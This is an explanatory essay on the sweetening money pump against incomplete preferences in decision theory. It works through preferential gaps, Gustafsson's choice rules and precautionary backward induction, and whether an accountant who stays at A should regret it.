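# The sweetening money pump against incomplete preferences, and whether regret at the worse outcome is rational

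## Preferential gaps and how sweetening reveals them

The sweetening money pump is an argument in decision theory against incomplete preferences. An agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. In the pump, such an agent starts with an option A, may trade it for B, and may then trade B for a slightly improved A. If she keeps A at the start, she ends with less than she could have had, and she may regret it. The dispute is over whether that regret is reasonable and, if it is, whether it shows that rational preferences must be complete.

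Expected utility theory, the orthodox theory of rational choice, requires complete preferences. It assigns every outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of their possible utilities. For any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so utilities cannot represent someone who neither prefers one of two outcomes nor is indifferent between them. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield conclude that the orthodox theory gives such a person no guidance and should be changed. Defenders of the theory must instead show that incomplete preferences are irrational, and they use money-pump arguments to try to do so.

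### Preference, indifference and the gap

The relations at issue are all defined in terms of weak preference, where X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The comparison may hold in one direction, both, or neither.

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ≻ and ∼ are the usual signs for strict preference and indifference. Authors vary more in the sign they use for a gap. Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. It allows strict preference and indifference but rules out gaps. It covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, though A, B and the improved A (written A+) are all certain outcomes.

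In everyday English, someone who says she is "indifferent" between bowling and a picnic may mean that she likes them equally, or only that she has no preference. Bales and colleagues largely avoid the word for that reason.

The fact that a person faced with two options has to take one of them doesn't show that her preferences are complete. If she always takes X over Y, we can infer that she prefers X. If she sometimes takes X and sometimes Y, or tosses a coin, that is evidence that she has no strict preference, but she could have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent. Nor does picking an option create a preference that was missing before. Someone who tosses a coin between two jobs ends up with a job, but she need not have come to think it at least as good as the other. The Maximization Rule in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) covers such cases. It permits an agent to choose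 any option unless she strictly prefers another available option, so if she has a gap between the only two options on offer, she may take either.

### Sweetening and souring

The definitions of indifference and preferential gaps do little to show why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent satisfies expected utility theory, and we relabel all her indifferences as gaps. Gustafsson observes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that she would be no easier to exploit than before and would be, for practical purposes, the same agent. If gaps do differ from indifference in practice, the difference should appear when one of the options changes slightly.

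A sweetening of an option is the same option made better in one respect that the agent cares about, and a souring is the same option made worse in one such respect. Money is the usual example, but anything the agent cares about will do, and an extra dollar is not a sweetening for someone who does not care about money.

If an agent is indifferent between two options, any change that makes one of them better or worse, however small, breaks the tie. For example, she might be indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. Adding a bill to one pot makes her prefer that pot, and removing a bill makes her prefer the other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley contrasts the pots with a choice between a Fabergé egg and the agent's long-lost wedding album, where she also prefers neither. She prefers the egg with a dollar bill to the egg alone, but she may still not prefer it to the album.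 If so, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album and is not indifferent. The gap only has to survive some sweetenings, so she can have one even if adding a million dollars might make her prefer the egg.

Bales and colleagues imagine that your mother is in a valley about to flood, your father is on a slope below an avalanche, and you can save only one. You have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims, so saving your father and losing your mother now comes with a small benefit. If the two rescues were equally good, the counselling would break the tie, and you would be rationally required to save your father. Bales and colleagues find that implausible for at least some agents. They take the same view of a trivial choice between bowling and a picnic when the tram fare to the picnic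 goes up by ten cents.

They also argue that people cannot have complete preferences, because they can carry out only finitely many computations in a lifetime, while their actions have infinitely many possible outcomes. Since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, nobody can be obliged to have complete preferences. This may well explain why no human has complete preferences over everything, but it is less relevant to the egg and the album, where the agent has three options to compare and can think about each for as long as she likes.

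### What the small-improvement argument assumes

The small-improvement argument infers a preferential gap between A and B when sweetening A to A+ still leaves the agent with no preference between A+ and B. It assumes that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and who prefers A+ to A, would also prefer A+ to B. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, call the underlying principle PI-transitivity: if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z. They prove that the small-improvement argument is valid for a given trio of options exactly when the agent's preferences among the three satisfy this principle.

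The relevant half of the proof starts with an agent who prefers neither A nor B, prefers A+ to A, and does not prefer A+ to B. If she were indifferent between A and B, then A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B would imply A+ ≻ B, contradicting the assumption that she does not prefer A+ to B. So she is not indifferent between A and B, and since she prefers neither, she has a preferential gap. The same argument with a souring instead of a sweetening needs the mirror-image principle that X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z.

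If PI-transitivity can fail, the pattern has another explanation. The agent might have A+ ≻ A, A ∼ B and B ∼ A+. Her preferences would then be complete, because she either prefers one option or is indifferent in every pair, and acyclic, because there is no cycle of strict preferences, but they would not be transitive. Van Hees and colleagues point out that an observer who knows only how she responds to the sweetening cannot rule this out. Someone more confident of Completeness than of transitivity could take the egg and the album as a counterexample to transitivity.

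One way to block that reading is to build the principle into the definition of equality. Bales and colleagues count two things as equal in value only if whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. On that definition, sweetening one of two equal things always makes it better than the other. But "not equal" then covers looser ties as well as gaps, so the definition secures the inference without showing that the agent has no ranking.

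Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition than full transitivity, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, though not where. Under Suzumura consistency, if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. A and B could still be tied, with the only gap between B and A+. The sweetening pump assumes an agent who has both gaps, one between A and B and another between B and A+.

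Gustafsson stipulates that preferential gaps are insensitive to some souring. This guarantees only that one of the two options can get a little worse without removing the gap. To extend this to the other option, he assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rational agents are symmetrical in this respect. If an agent is so perplexed by the comparison that a small loss on one side doesn't settle it, a small loss on the other side shouldn't settle it either. He acknowledges that this is a substantial assumption, though it seems natural for a person torn between two very different goods.

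### An example with two weightings

Thornley also gives a small numerical model of a preferential gap. An agent cares about love and money but has no single rate for trading one for the other. Outcome A is a career as an accountant, scoring 0 for love and 10 for money. A+ is the same career with slightly better pay. B is a career as a musician, scoring 10 for love and 0 for money. Two weightings of love against money seem reasonable to her.

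| Outcome | (love, money) | Weighting 1: 0.4 love, 0.6 money | Weighting 2: 0.6 love, 0.4 money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | (0, 11) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 |

She weakly prefers one outcome to another if and only if it scores at least as high on both weightings. A+ scores higher than A on both, so A+ ≻ A. A scores higher than B on the first weighting but lower on the second, so A ∥ B. The same is true of A+ and B despite the extra pay, so A+ ∥ B.

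The model also determines how much sweetening it takes to close the gap. If the accountant's love score stays at 0 and only the money score varies, the agent prefers the accountant's career once the money score reaches 15, where it ties with B on the second weighting and is far ahead on the first. She prefers the musician's career once the money score falls to 6⅔, and she has a gap anywhere in between. By contrast, for an agent who weights love and money equally, at 0.5 each, A and B both score 5 and A+ scores 5.5, so any rise in pay makes her prefer the accountant's career.

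The preferences in this model are transitive, because each weighting yields a transitive ranking and the comparisons on which two transitive rankings agree are also transitive. The model therefore describes a true gap, which no single utility function can represent. A function that gave A and B the same number would rank A+ above B, and one that gave them different numbers would rank one of A and B above the other.

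### Unknown and indeterminate preferences

The same table could also describe an agent who has a settled ranking, the one in the first column of scores, but has not discovered it yet. She would hesitate between A and B, and still hesitate between A+ and B, even though she prefers A to B. Her preferences are complete, but she does not know them, and more reflection might reveal them to her.

Or suppose that she has a complete ranking, but there is no fact of the matter about which of the two candidate rankings is hers, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Both candidates satisfy Completeness, so it is determinately true that she weakly prefers A to B or weakly prefers B to A, but indeterminate which. If she has a preferential gap instead, it is determinately false that she weakly prefers either option to the other.

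In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) considers somebody who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law and does not want to judge that either is at least as preferred as the other. This person's preferences could be read as incomplete or as indeterminate. Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for the transitivity of rational preferences fails if such preferences may be incomplete, but works if they may be indeterminate but must be complete.

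Sweetening is good evidence against indifference, but it does little to distinguish a preferential gap from an indeterminate ranking, because an agent with either would be just as reluctant to judge A+ better than B. Someone who thinks that every hard choice is a case of indeterminacy can therefore accept Completeness without denying anything about how hard choices feel. The sweetening money pump concerns agents with a preferential gap, who definitely neither prefer one option to the other nor are indifferent between them.

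### What a money-pump argument tries to show

The first money pump in the literature, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955 and which Gustafsson retells, exploits cyclic preferences rather than preferential gaps. A professor is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because it has more prestige, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. If a dean charges her $20 for each swap, three swaps return her to the original offer with $60 less.

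As it stands, this proves little, because the professor treats each swap as though it were the last. Under Gustafsson's stricter definition, a money-pump argument must describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational agent with the suspect preferences ends up paying for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decision problem she faced. If she didn't know, the argument would have no force, since anyone can lose money to someone who knows more, and the loss need not show that her preferences are irrational.

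Decision theorists draw such situations as trees. Each square, or node, is a point where the agent chooses. One branch accepts the trade and the other declines it, and the tips are the final outcomes. Her preferences stay the same throughout. If she can see the whole tree, she can reason backwards from its tips by working out what she would do at the last node and treating that as settled when she considers the one before.

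This kind of foresight protects the professor from a simple version of the dean's scheme, in which only the last swap, from associate back to full professor, costs money. She can see that she would pay for that swap, so accepting the associate post would leave her a full professor with less money. She likes that less than staying an assistant professor, so she declines and pays nothing. But the dean can put the costly offer first. Suppose she is already a full professor, and he asks for $20 to let her keep the post and make no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post, and if she refuses that, for the assistant post. She would accept the last offer, and because she prefers the associate post to the assistant post, she would accept the associate post when he offered it. She also prefers being a full professor with $20 less to being an associate, so her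 strict preferences lead her to pay the $20 at once.

The argument uses two principles to get from her loss to a conclusion about her preferences. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, however unlikely, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson thinks that being rational should not depend on which offers the agent happens to get.

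The word "force" is hard to apply once the preferences contain gaps. Bales and colleagues describe an agent with a gap between A and B, and between A and B+, who swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for B+, swaps B+ for A, and begins again. The Maximization Rule permits every step, so she can go on paying indefinitely, but it requires only the exchange of B for B+. Her preferences are also Suzumura-consistent, which means they contain no cycle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. Van Hees and colleagues take this to exclude money pumps. Her preferences meet the condition because at two of the three swaps she does not even weakly prefer what she receives to what she gives up. She could have stopped at either without acting against any preference. The sweetening pump is further still from the professor's case, since the agent who ends at A has paid nobody and still holds what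 she began with, though she has missed an improvement, which may or may not count as a loss.

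## Building the sweetening money pump and finding who ends at A

Suppose the agent who cares about love and money, and has two reasonable ways of weighting them, already works as an accountant (A). An orchestra offers her a job (B), and to accept it she must leave the accountancy firm. If she leaves, the firm will offer to have her back at slightly better pay (A+), but it will offer her nothing if she stays. She knows all this before she decides.

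At node 1, she chooses between keeping A and taking B. She reaches node 2 only if she takes B, and there she chooses between keeping B and taking A+. She has three plans.

| Plan | Choice at node 1 | Choice at node 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Keep A | None | A |
| Leave | Take B | Keep B | B |
| Leave and return | Take B | Take A+ | A+ |

Her preferences are A+ ≻ A, A ∥ B and B ∥ A+. Staying is a dominated plan, because she could have followed another plan that ends at A+, which she strictly prefers to A. But at node 1 her immediate choice is between A and B, and she prefers neither to the other, so she can keep A without choosing the less preferred of the two jobs.

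She can't get A+ at node 1, so we need to say what it means for A+ to have been available. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a plan specifies a choice at every node that the agent can reach while following it. A plan is available if she can follow it intentionally, which means that at each node along the way she would intend to carry out the rest. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in his decision problems is available in this sense. In our example, nothing prevents the agent from leaving the firm intending to go back, and then doing so.

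### Why the agent needs both gaps

Suppose she has a gap between A and B, but the raise is large enough to make her prefer A+ to B. In the numerical model this happens once the raise takes the accountant's money score from 10 to 15. She would then take A+ at node 2. She can foresee this at node 1, so her choice there is effectively between A and A+, and she leaves the firm. The pump can work on her only if the raise is worth less than five points, so what she gives up by staying can't be very large compared with the gap.

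Now suppose she has a gap between B and A+ but none between A and B. If her preferences are transitive, she must prefer B to A. If she preferred A to B, or were indifferent between them, her preference for A+ over A would make her prefer A+ to B, and there would be no gap at node 2. Both outcomes she can reach by leaving are therefore better than A, so she leaves in this case too.

We can compare her with agents who have complete, transitive preferences, know the whole tree, and reason backwards from node 2. All of them prefer A+ to A, so they differ only in where they rank B.

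- A ≻ B: By transitivity, A+ ≻ B, so the agent would take A+ at node 2. At node 1 she takes B on the way to A+, even though B is the outcome she likes least.
- A ∼ B: It again follows that A+ ≻ B, so she takes B and then A+.
- B ≻ A: She may rank B above A+, level with it, or between A+ and A. Depending on which, she ends with B, with either, or with A+, and she prefers all of these to A.

None of these agents ends at A. For example, an agent who used only weighting 1 would rank B last, so she would leave and return, while one who used only weighting 2 would rank B first and leave for good. The same is true of any completion of the original agent's preferences, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all her preferences and fills in the gaps. If the completion is transitive, someone who followed it with foresight would take B at node 1.

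The agent with gaps can defend staying at A only by judging node 1 on weighting 1 while expecting to act on weighting 2 at node 2. On weighting 1, A is better than B, so she has a reason to stay if leaving will end in B. But leaving will end in B only if she keeps B at node 2, and on weighting 1 she should take A+ there. Weighting 2 favours keeping B at node 2, but it also favours leaving at node 1.

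The comparison with complete agents assumes that they trust their later selves. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and believes that taking B would be irrational. She might think that if she ever reached node 2, she would already have made one mistake and might make another, by keeping B when she prefers A+. If she expects to keep B, taking it looks like a mistake, so she stays. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires people to keep trusting themselves at nodes they could reach only by choosing irrationally, and he designs some of his pumps to avoid relying on that assumption. The comparison here only requires the agent to trust that she will take the better of two jobs when she has a preference between them.

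Transitivity matters more, because an agent with the complete but intransitive pattern A+ ≻ A, A ∼ B and B ∼ A+ would be just as free to choose either option at both nodes as the agent with gaps, and could end at A in the same way. Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which someone is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and stays indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. He replies that such indifference is as insensitive to small changes as gaps are, and that the pump he uses against gaps can be adapted to it. An agent who ends at A may therefore have violated transitivity rather than Completeness.

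### Where the pump comes from

The sweetening pump grew out of a proposal about how to act when one has no preference. In the essay *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) suggested interpreting a lack of preference between two options as a disposition to keep whichever option one already has. His example is a committee that must agree unanimously to any change of pizza. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse. Wentworth claimed that nobody could exploit such a committee and that it would not throw away resources.

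In 2023 Thornley stated the proposal as a rule to trade only when offered something you strictly prefer to what you have. He agreed that the rule protects an agent whose second offer would be a worse version of what she started with. But in the sweetening money pump, the second offer would be a better version, A+, and an agent who follows the rule refuses B and so never gets the chance to take it.

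Later that year, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) withdrew the earlier claim in *Why Not Subagents?* and gave an example with the same structure. John and David have to share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. These are their utilities for the three relevant toppings.

| Topping | John | David | Place in the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | A |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | B |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | A+ |

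John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can only get pepperoni by first swapping to anchovy, they keep mushroom.

The original example doesn't include that condition. Wentworth and Lorell first imagine that John and David get three offers, each to swap whatever they are holding for a randomly chosen pizza. If they have mushroom and someone offers them pepperoni, they both agree at once. To turn the example into the sweetening pump, we have to suppose that the seller will accept only anchovy for the pepperoni. A pepperoni pizza also isn't a mushroom pizza improved in one respect, so it is not strictly a sweetening, but the pump needs only a strict preference for A+ over A.

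Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if they contain this pattern, in which someone prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. They argue that if acyclic preferences over finitely many options don't contain the pattern, a utility function can represent them, with each missing preference treated as a tie. If they are right, then whenever no utility function can represent an agent's acyclic preferences over a finite set, three of her options have the pattern the pump needs. If her preferences are also transitive, both of the missing preferences are gaps. The pump then only requires someone to offer her the three options in the right order.

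### How it differs from the souring pump

The souring money pump has the same tree, except that at node 2 the agent may trade B for A-, a slightly worse version of A. She prefers A to A-, but has gaps between A and B and between B and A-. In our example, the firm would take her back only at lower pay, so if she makes both trades, she ends up in her old job with a pay cut. Gustafsson credits this pump to Ruth Chang. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on incommensurable values, Chang (1997) found the existing arguments that some options are incomparable uncompelling.

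In both pumps, one option has a better and a worse version, and the agent has a gap between each version and B. She starts the souring pump with the better version and can end up with the worse, while in the sweetening pump she starts with the worse version and can fail to get the better.

This affects how bad the outcome seems. Someone who takes a pay cut to return to her old job has lost something she had, while someone who never leaves has only missed a raise. If she cares only about final outcomes, this difference shouldn't matter much, because in both cases she ends with the worse version when she could have had the better one. If she cares more about losses than about missed gains, it might matter a lot, but then a job with a pay cut and a job without a raise may not be comparable in the way the labels A and A- suggest.

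The mistake in the souring pump is also harder to find, because the agent makes two choices and her preferences rule out neither. One proposal puts the mistake at node 2. If she assumes that her earlier choice was rational, she must keep B, since taking A- would mean that she had given up A for something worse. Gustafsson calls this forward induction and rejects it. He relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational status of the options at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. At node 2 she can no longer get A, so under this principle A has no bearing on her choice between B and A-, and she has a gap between those two.

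Gustafsson therefore puts the mistake at node 1. Looking back from A-, the agent has no reason to regret her second choice, because she only turned down B, which she doesn't prefer to A-. In her first choice she turned down A, which she does prefer to A-. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later, so taking B at node 1 is a mistake even if she then keeps B.

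In the sweetening pump, an agent who ends at A has made only one choice, so any mistake this time is her refusal to trade at node 1. Decision-Tree Separability doesn't excuse the refusal, because it excludes only outcomes she can no longer reach, and at node 1 she can still reach A+. To criticise her for keeping A, a defender of Completeness therefore doesn't need a principle for dividing the blame between two choices.

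No one makes money from her either. In the souring pump, an exploiter hopes that the agent will make both trades, so that he gets B back and keeps the difference between A and A-. Even there his profit isn't secure, since she may stop at B, and he may not want to exchange B for A. An exploiter has no reason to set up the sweetening pump, since he gets nothing if she keeps A and loses if she makes both trades, because he has then given her A+ in exchange for A.

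### Whether it counts as a money pump

Strictly speaking, the sweetening pump is not a money pump as Gustafsson defines one, because an agent who keeps A pays nothing. Suppose an agent would end up with X if she walked away from all of an exploiter's offers, but with X-, a souring of X that she likes less, if she followed another plan. Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability forbids her to follow that other plan if she knows what decision problem she faces. The principle doesn't apply to the sweetening pump. A is a souring of A+, since it is the same job with lower pay, but she gets A by walking away from every offer and has to accept two offers to get A+.

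A broader principle would apply: one should never follow a plan if one prefers the outcome of another available plan. Gustafsson says this principle would make his task much easier, but he declines to use it because it would condemn clearly rational preferences in some problems with an infinite series of trades. One could avoid this objection by limiting the principle to finite problems, which would still cover the sweetening pump because it has only two steps. But the limited principle would need its own defence. The idea that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free doesn't support it, because an agent can violate the limited principle without paying anyone.

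The sweetening pump also does not force the agent into the worse outcome. In Gustafsson's terms, a pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The agent's preferences at most permit her to keep A, because she could take B at node 1 without acting against any of them. Whether she ends at A therefore depends on the rule she uses to choose.

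### Which rules lead to A

If the agent trades only for what she strictly prefers, she always ends at A. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she refuses the first trade. The same refusal protects her in the souring pump, where keeping A is a good result.

A myopic agent judges each choice as if it were her last. If she also chooses freely wherever the Maximization Rule allows, she may keep A or take B at node 1, and if she reaches node 2, she may keep B or take A+. She could therefore end at A, B or A+.

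A myopic agent can end at A even if her preferences have no gaps. Suppose she ranks A+ ≻ A ≻ B. At node 1 she compares A with B, prefers A, and keeps it, so she is certain to end at A, whereas a myopic agent with gaps might not. *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of the kind of reasoning she lacks. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, it can make sense to trade down to mushroom and then up to sausage. An agent who only trades for what she prefers at that moment will miss such opportunities, whether or not her preferences are complete. So if a myopic agent with gaps ends at A, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the fault lies in her preferences or her failure to look ahead.

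An agent might instead choose among whole plans. She compares the outcomes of all the available plans, picks a plan whose outcome is acceptable among them, and starts it without asking whether she will stick to it. Gustafsson calls this naive choice. In the sweetening pump, she compares A, B and A+ and rejects A because she prefers A+. Both remaining plans begin with taking B, so she takes it. If she changes her mind at node 2, she still gets an outcome that was acceptable from the start.

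She is less safe in the souring pump. There she compares A, B and A-, and rejects only A-. She may set out to get B, but at node 2 she can reach only B or A-. She rejected A- because A was better, and A is no longer available, so she may now take A-. Thornley's Caprice Rule also has her compare whole sequences of trades, but it requires her to stick to the original comparison afterwards.

The result of ordinary backward induction depends on what she predicts she will do at node 2. If she predicts that she will take A+, her choice at node 1 is between A and A+, so she must take B to reach A+. If she predicts that she will keep B, her choice is between A and B, and she may keep A. Her preferences don't support either prediction, because she has a preferential gap between B and A+. Gustafsson observes of the souring pump that it is unclear how an agent should take such a later choice into account,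 and the same is true here. Ordinary backward induction therefore doesn't prevent her from ending at A unless she has some further reason to expect that she will take A+.

Under self-regulation, a rule that Gustafsson takes from Ahmed, she must avoid any option that could lead, through permitted choices, to an outcome she would have rejected in a direct choice among all the plans. She would reject A in a direct choice because A+ is available. Taking B can lead only to B or A+, neither of which she would reject, so she must take B. In the souring pump, she must keep A because taking B could lead to A-.

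Gustafsson's own rule is precautionary backward induction. To apply it, we list the outcomes that each option could lead to if the agent chose nothing irrational afterwards, which he calls its rationally allowed outcomes. It is irrational to choose one option over another if two conditions hold:

- some allowed outcome of the first option is less preferred than some allowed outcome of the second;
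- no allowed outcome of the second option is less preferred than any allowed outcome of the first.

He uses the rule to forbid taking B in the souring pump, where the trade could turn out worse than keeping A and could not turn out better. We can apply the same definition to the sweetening pump. The only allowed outcome of keeping A is A. Neither choice at node 2 is irrational, so the allowed outcomes of taking B are B and A+. The first condition is met because she prefers A+ to A, and the second is met because she does not prefer A to either B or A+. Precautionary backward induction therefore forbids her to keep A.

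| Rule | Possible outcomes in the sweetening pump | Possible outcomes in the souring pump |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only for what you strictly prefer | A | A |
| Myopic free choice | A, B or A+ | A, B or A- |
| Choice among whole plans | B or A+ | A, B or A- |
| Ordinary backward induction, with no firm prediction | A, B or A+ | A, B or A- |
| Self-regulation | B or A+ | A |
| Precautionary backward induction | B or A+ | A |

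The last two rules avoid the dominated outcome in both pumps without requiring the agent to fill the gaps in her preferences. She can still choose freely between B and A+ at node 2.

But the case for precaution is weaker in the sweetening pump than in the souring pump. Gustafsson derives a narrower principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, from several assumptions about sequences of choices. It covers a choice between keeping an option and going on to a node where one might end up with a souring of it. In the sweetening pump, the agent might go on to something better, so the narrower principle doesn't apply. Only the general rule forbids keeping A, and Gustafsson describes his argument for that rule as slightly less conclusive.

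The general rule also does not depend on what the agent expects to do. Suppose she knows that whenever she has a gap, she sticks with what she has. If she takes the orchestra job, she is certain to stay in it. She might say that her real choice is between A and B, and that a raise she would never accept is no reason to leave. Precautionary backward induction still forbids her to stay, because taking A+ at node 2 would not be irrational and so remains an allowed outcome.

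Gustafsson discusses a similar worry about the souring pump, where the agent is certain that a tie-breaking rule will lead her to keep B. By Decision-Tree Separability, it would not be irrational for her to break her own rule, since only her preferences over what she can still get matter at node 2. He thinks the worry is tempting because we imagine that it would be irrational. This explains why A+ counts as an allowed outcome, but it is less clear why an outcome she is certain not to choose should settle what she does now. In the souring pump she can at least say that she is guarding against a loss, but in the sweetening pump she would have to give up A for a gain she doesn't expect to get.

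### When she is unsure what she will do at node 2

Suppose now that at node 1 she thinks she would later take A+ with probability p and keep B with probability 1 − p, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. The offers are still certain, and she is uncertain only about her own choice. Leaving the firm is then like accepting a gamble between A+ and B.

To compare the gamble with A, we need a further assumption about how her two weightings apply to risk. Let us assume that she applies each weighting to expected scores, and that she weakly prefers one prospect to another if and only if it does at least as well on both. On weighting 1, A+ scores 6.6, B scores 4 and A scores 6. Leaving beats staying if

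6.6p + 4(1 − p) > 6.

This simplifies to 2.6p > 2, so p must exceed 10/13, or about 0.77. On weighting 2, leaving has an expected score of 4.4p + 6(1 − p), which is at least 4.4. A scores 4, so leaving is better whatever p is.

If p is above 10/13, leaving is better on both weightings, so she must leave. At exactly 10/13, the options tie on weighting 1 but leaving is better on weighting 2, so she still prefers to leave. If p is below 10/13, staying is better on weighting 1 and leaving is better on weighting 2. She then has a gap between the two options, and a rule that compares expected scores permits her to keep A because staying is not worse on both weightings. For example, if she would toss a fair coin at node 2, leaving has an expected score of 5.3 on weighting 1, against 6 for staying, and 5.2 on weighting 2, against 4 for staying.

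The threshold is high because the raise is small. On weighting 1, she gains 0.6 if she returns to the firm but loses 2 if she remains in the orchestra. If the raise is r points of money, she gains 0.6r by returning, so p must exceed 2/(2 + 0.6r). For a raise of a tenth of a point, she must be about 97 per cent confident that she will return. As the raise approaches five points, where the gap between B and A+ closes, the threshold falls towards 40 per cent.

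Precautionary backward induction gives a different answer whenever p is below 10/13. Under this rule she may not stay even if she would almost certainly keep B, because the rule depends on which outcomes are allowed, not how likely they are. She must also leave if she chooses among whole plans, since she can compare A directly with A+. In choosing among plans, she treats her return to the firm as something she can decide now, while in comparing expected scores she treats it as something she can only predict. If she could decide at node 1 that she would go back, p would be 1, and leaving would score 6.6 against 6 on one weighting and 4.4 against 4 on the other.

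## Judging whether regret at A is warranted

Suppose the accountant turns the orchestra down. Some time later she meets a colleague who left the firm for another job and came back on better pay, and she says that she regrets having stayed. She could mean any of three things:

- She prefers an outcome she could have had, A+, to the one she has.
- She thinks that she chose wrongly.
- She feels the loss of something good.

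Preferring the outcome of another choice, thinking one chose wrongly, and feeling a sense of loss often go together, but they don't always. Someone who declines a bet that would have won prefers the outcome of betting, and may still think she was right to decline. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely may think he chose wrongly, even though taking a taxi would only have left him with less money. Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, discusses a feeling of loss that involves neither a preference nor a mistake. Kieran Setiya briefly considered medicine and poetry before becoming a philosopher. He doesn't believe he would have had a better life as a doctor or a poet, but he feels a sense of loss when he imagines those lives. He hesitates to call this regret, apparently because he doesn't think he made a mistake. Richardson thinks it can be called regret. She defines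 regret as the discomfort we feel when things seem worse, given something we value, than they might have been.

The preference A+ ≻ A shows only how the accountant ranks two outcomes. Almost anyone would prefer their own job with a raise, including people who were never going to get one. If she could also have had A+, her feeling of loss is fitting. Richardson calls an emotion "fitting" when it is accurate, whether or not it is useful or morally good. The accountant's feeling is accurate in that case because she values money and has less of it than she could have had. Whether she chose wrongly is a separate question that depends on what she knew and could do at the time.

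Regret at A should also be mild. Hurka (1996) holds that our attitudes to good things should be proportional to how good they are. In the model with two weightings, A+ is better than A by 0.6 on one and by 0.4 on the other.

### Which choice she should regret

In the souring pump, Gustafsson uses regret to identify the first swap as the faulty choice. By that point in *Money-Pump Arguments*, he has already assumed that it is irrational to make both swaps. He has also assumed the Principle of Rational Decomposition, which says that if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. So he already knows that one of the swaps is a mistake, and he needs regret only to identify which one.

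The agent in the sweetening pump made only one choice, which was to keep A, so we don't need her regret to identify which choice was a mistake. She paid nobody, so we also can't assume that this choice was irrational, and her regret would have to show that it was.

Gustafsson's test also becomes ambiguous here. Under the test, an agent should regret a choice if she turned down something she prefers to her final holding. At node 1 the accountant turned down B, which she does not prefer to A. She therefore has nothing to regret if only the immediate alternative counts, but if everything she could still have reached counts, she also turned down A+, which she does prefer to A. The ambiguity does not matter in the souring pump, because there the agent could have had A with a single choice at node 1.

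Counting only the immediate alternative can't be right in general. On that test, the myopic agent who ranks A+ ≻ A ≻ B would have nothing to regret in keeping A, although she has given up a raise. We therefore have to consider later choices too. We can do this safely for her because her preferences determine what she would choose at node 2. The accountant's preferences don't determine this, so whether her regret is warranted depends partly on a choice she never had to make.

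Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, discuss a student in a similar position, who chooses economics over philosophy and then has to choose an occupation. How much he will regret economics depends on the career he thinks he would have had as a philosopher. They require him to suppose that, as a philosopher, he would have chosen as rationally as he does now and would have wondered in the same way about life as an economist. This requirement does little to settle what the accountant should imagine. Both choices at node 2 are permissible, so she can reasonably picture herself going back to the firm or staying in the orchestra.

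As Gustafsson holds, what the accountant would in fact have done later has no bearing on whether she chose rationally, though her beliefs about it may. Two accountants could have the same beliefs at node 1 and both keep A, even though one would have gone back to the firm and the other would have stayed in the orchestra. The one who would have gone back has lost a raise and may have more to be sorry about, but she has no more reason to reproach herself than the other.

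### If she knew that she could return

In the simplest case, the accountant knows about both offers and has no reason to doubt that she would accept the raise if she left intending to. She therefore knows of a plan she can follow that ends at A+, which she prefers to A. Her gap between A and B doesn't excuse staying, because she would have held B only temporarily before moving to A+. If she stays because she compared only the two jobs in front of her, she had the information she needed and failed to use it. Her regret then seems warranted in every sense, including the judgement that she chose wrongly.

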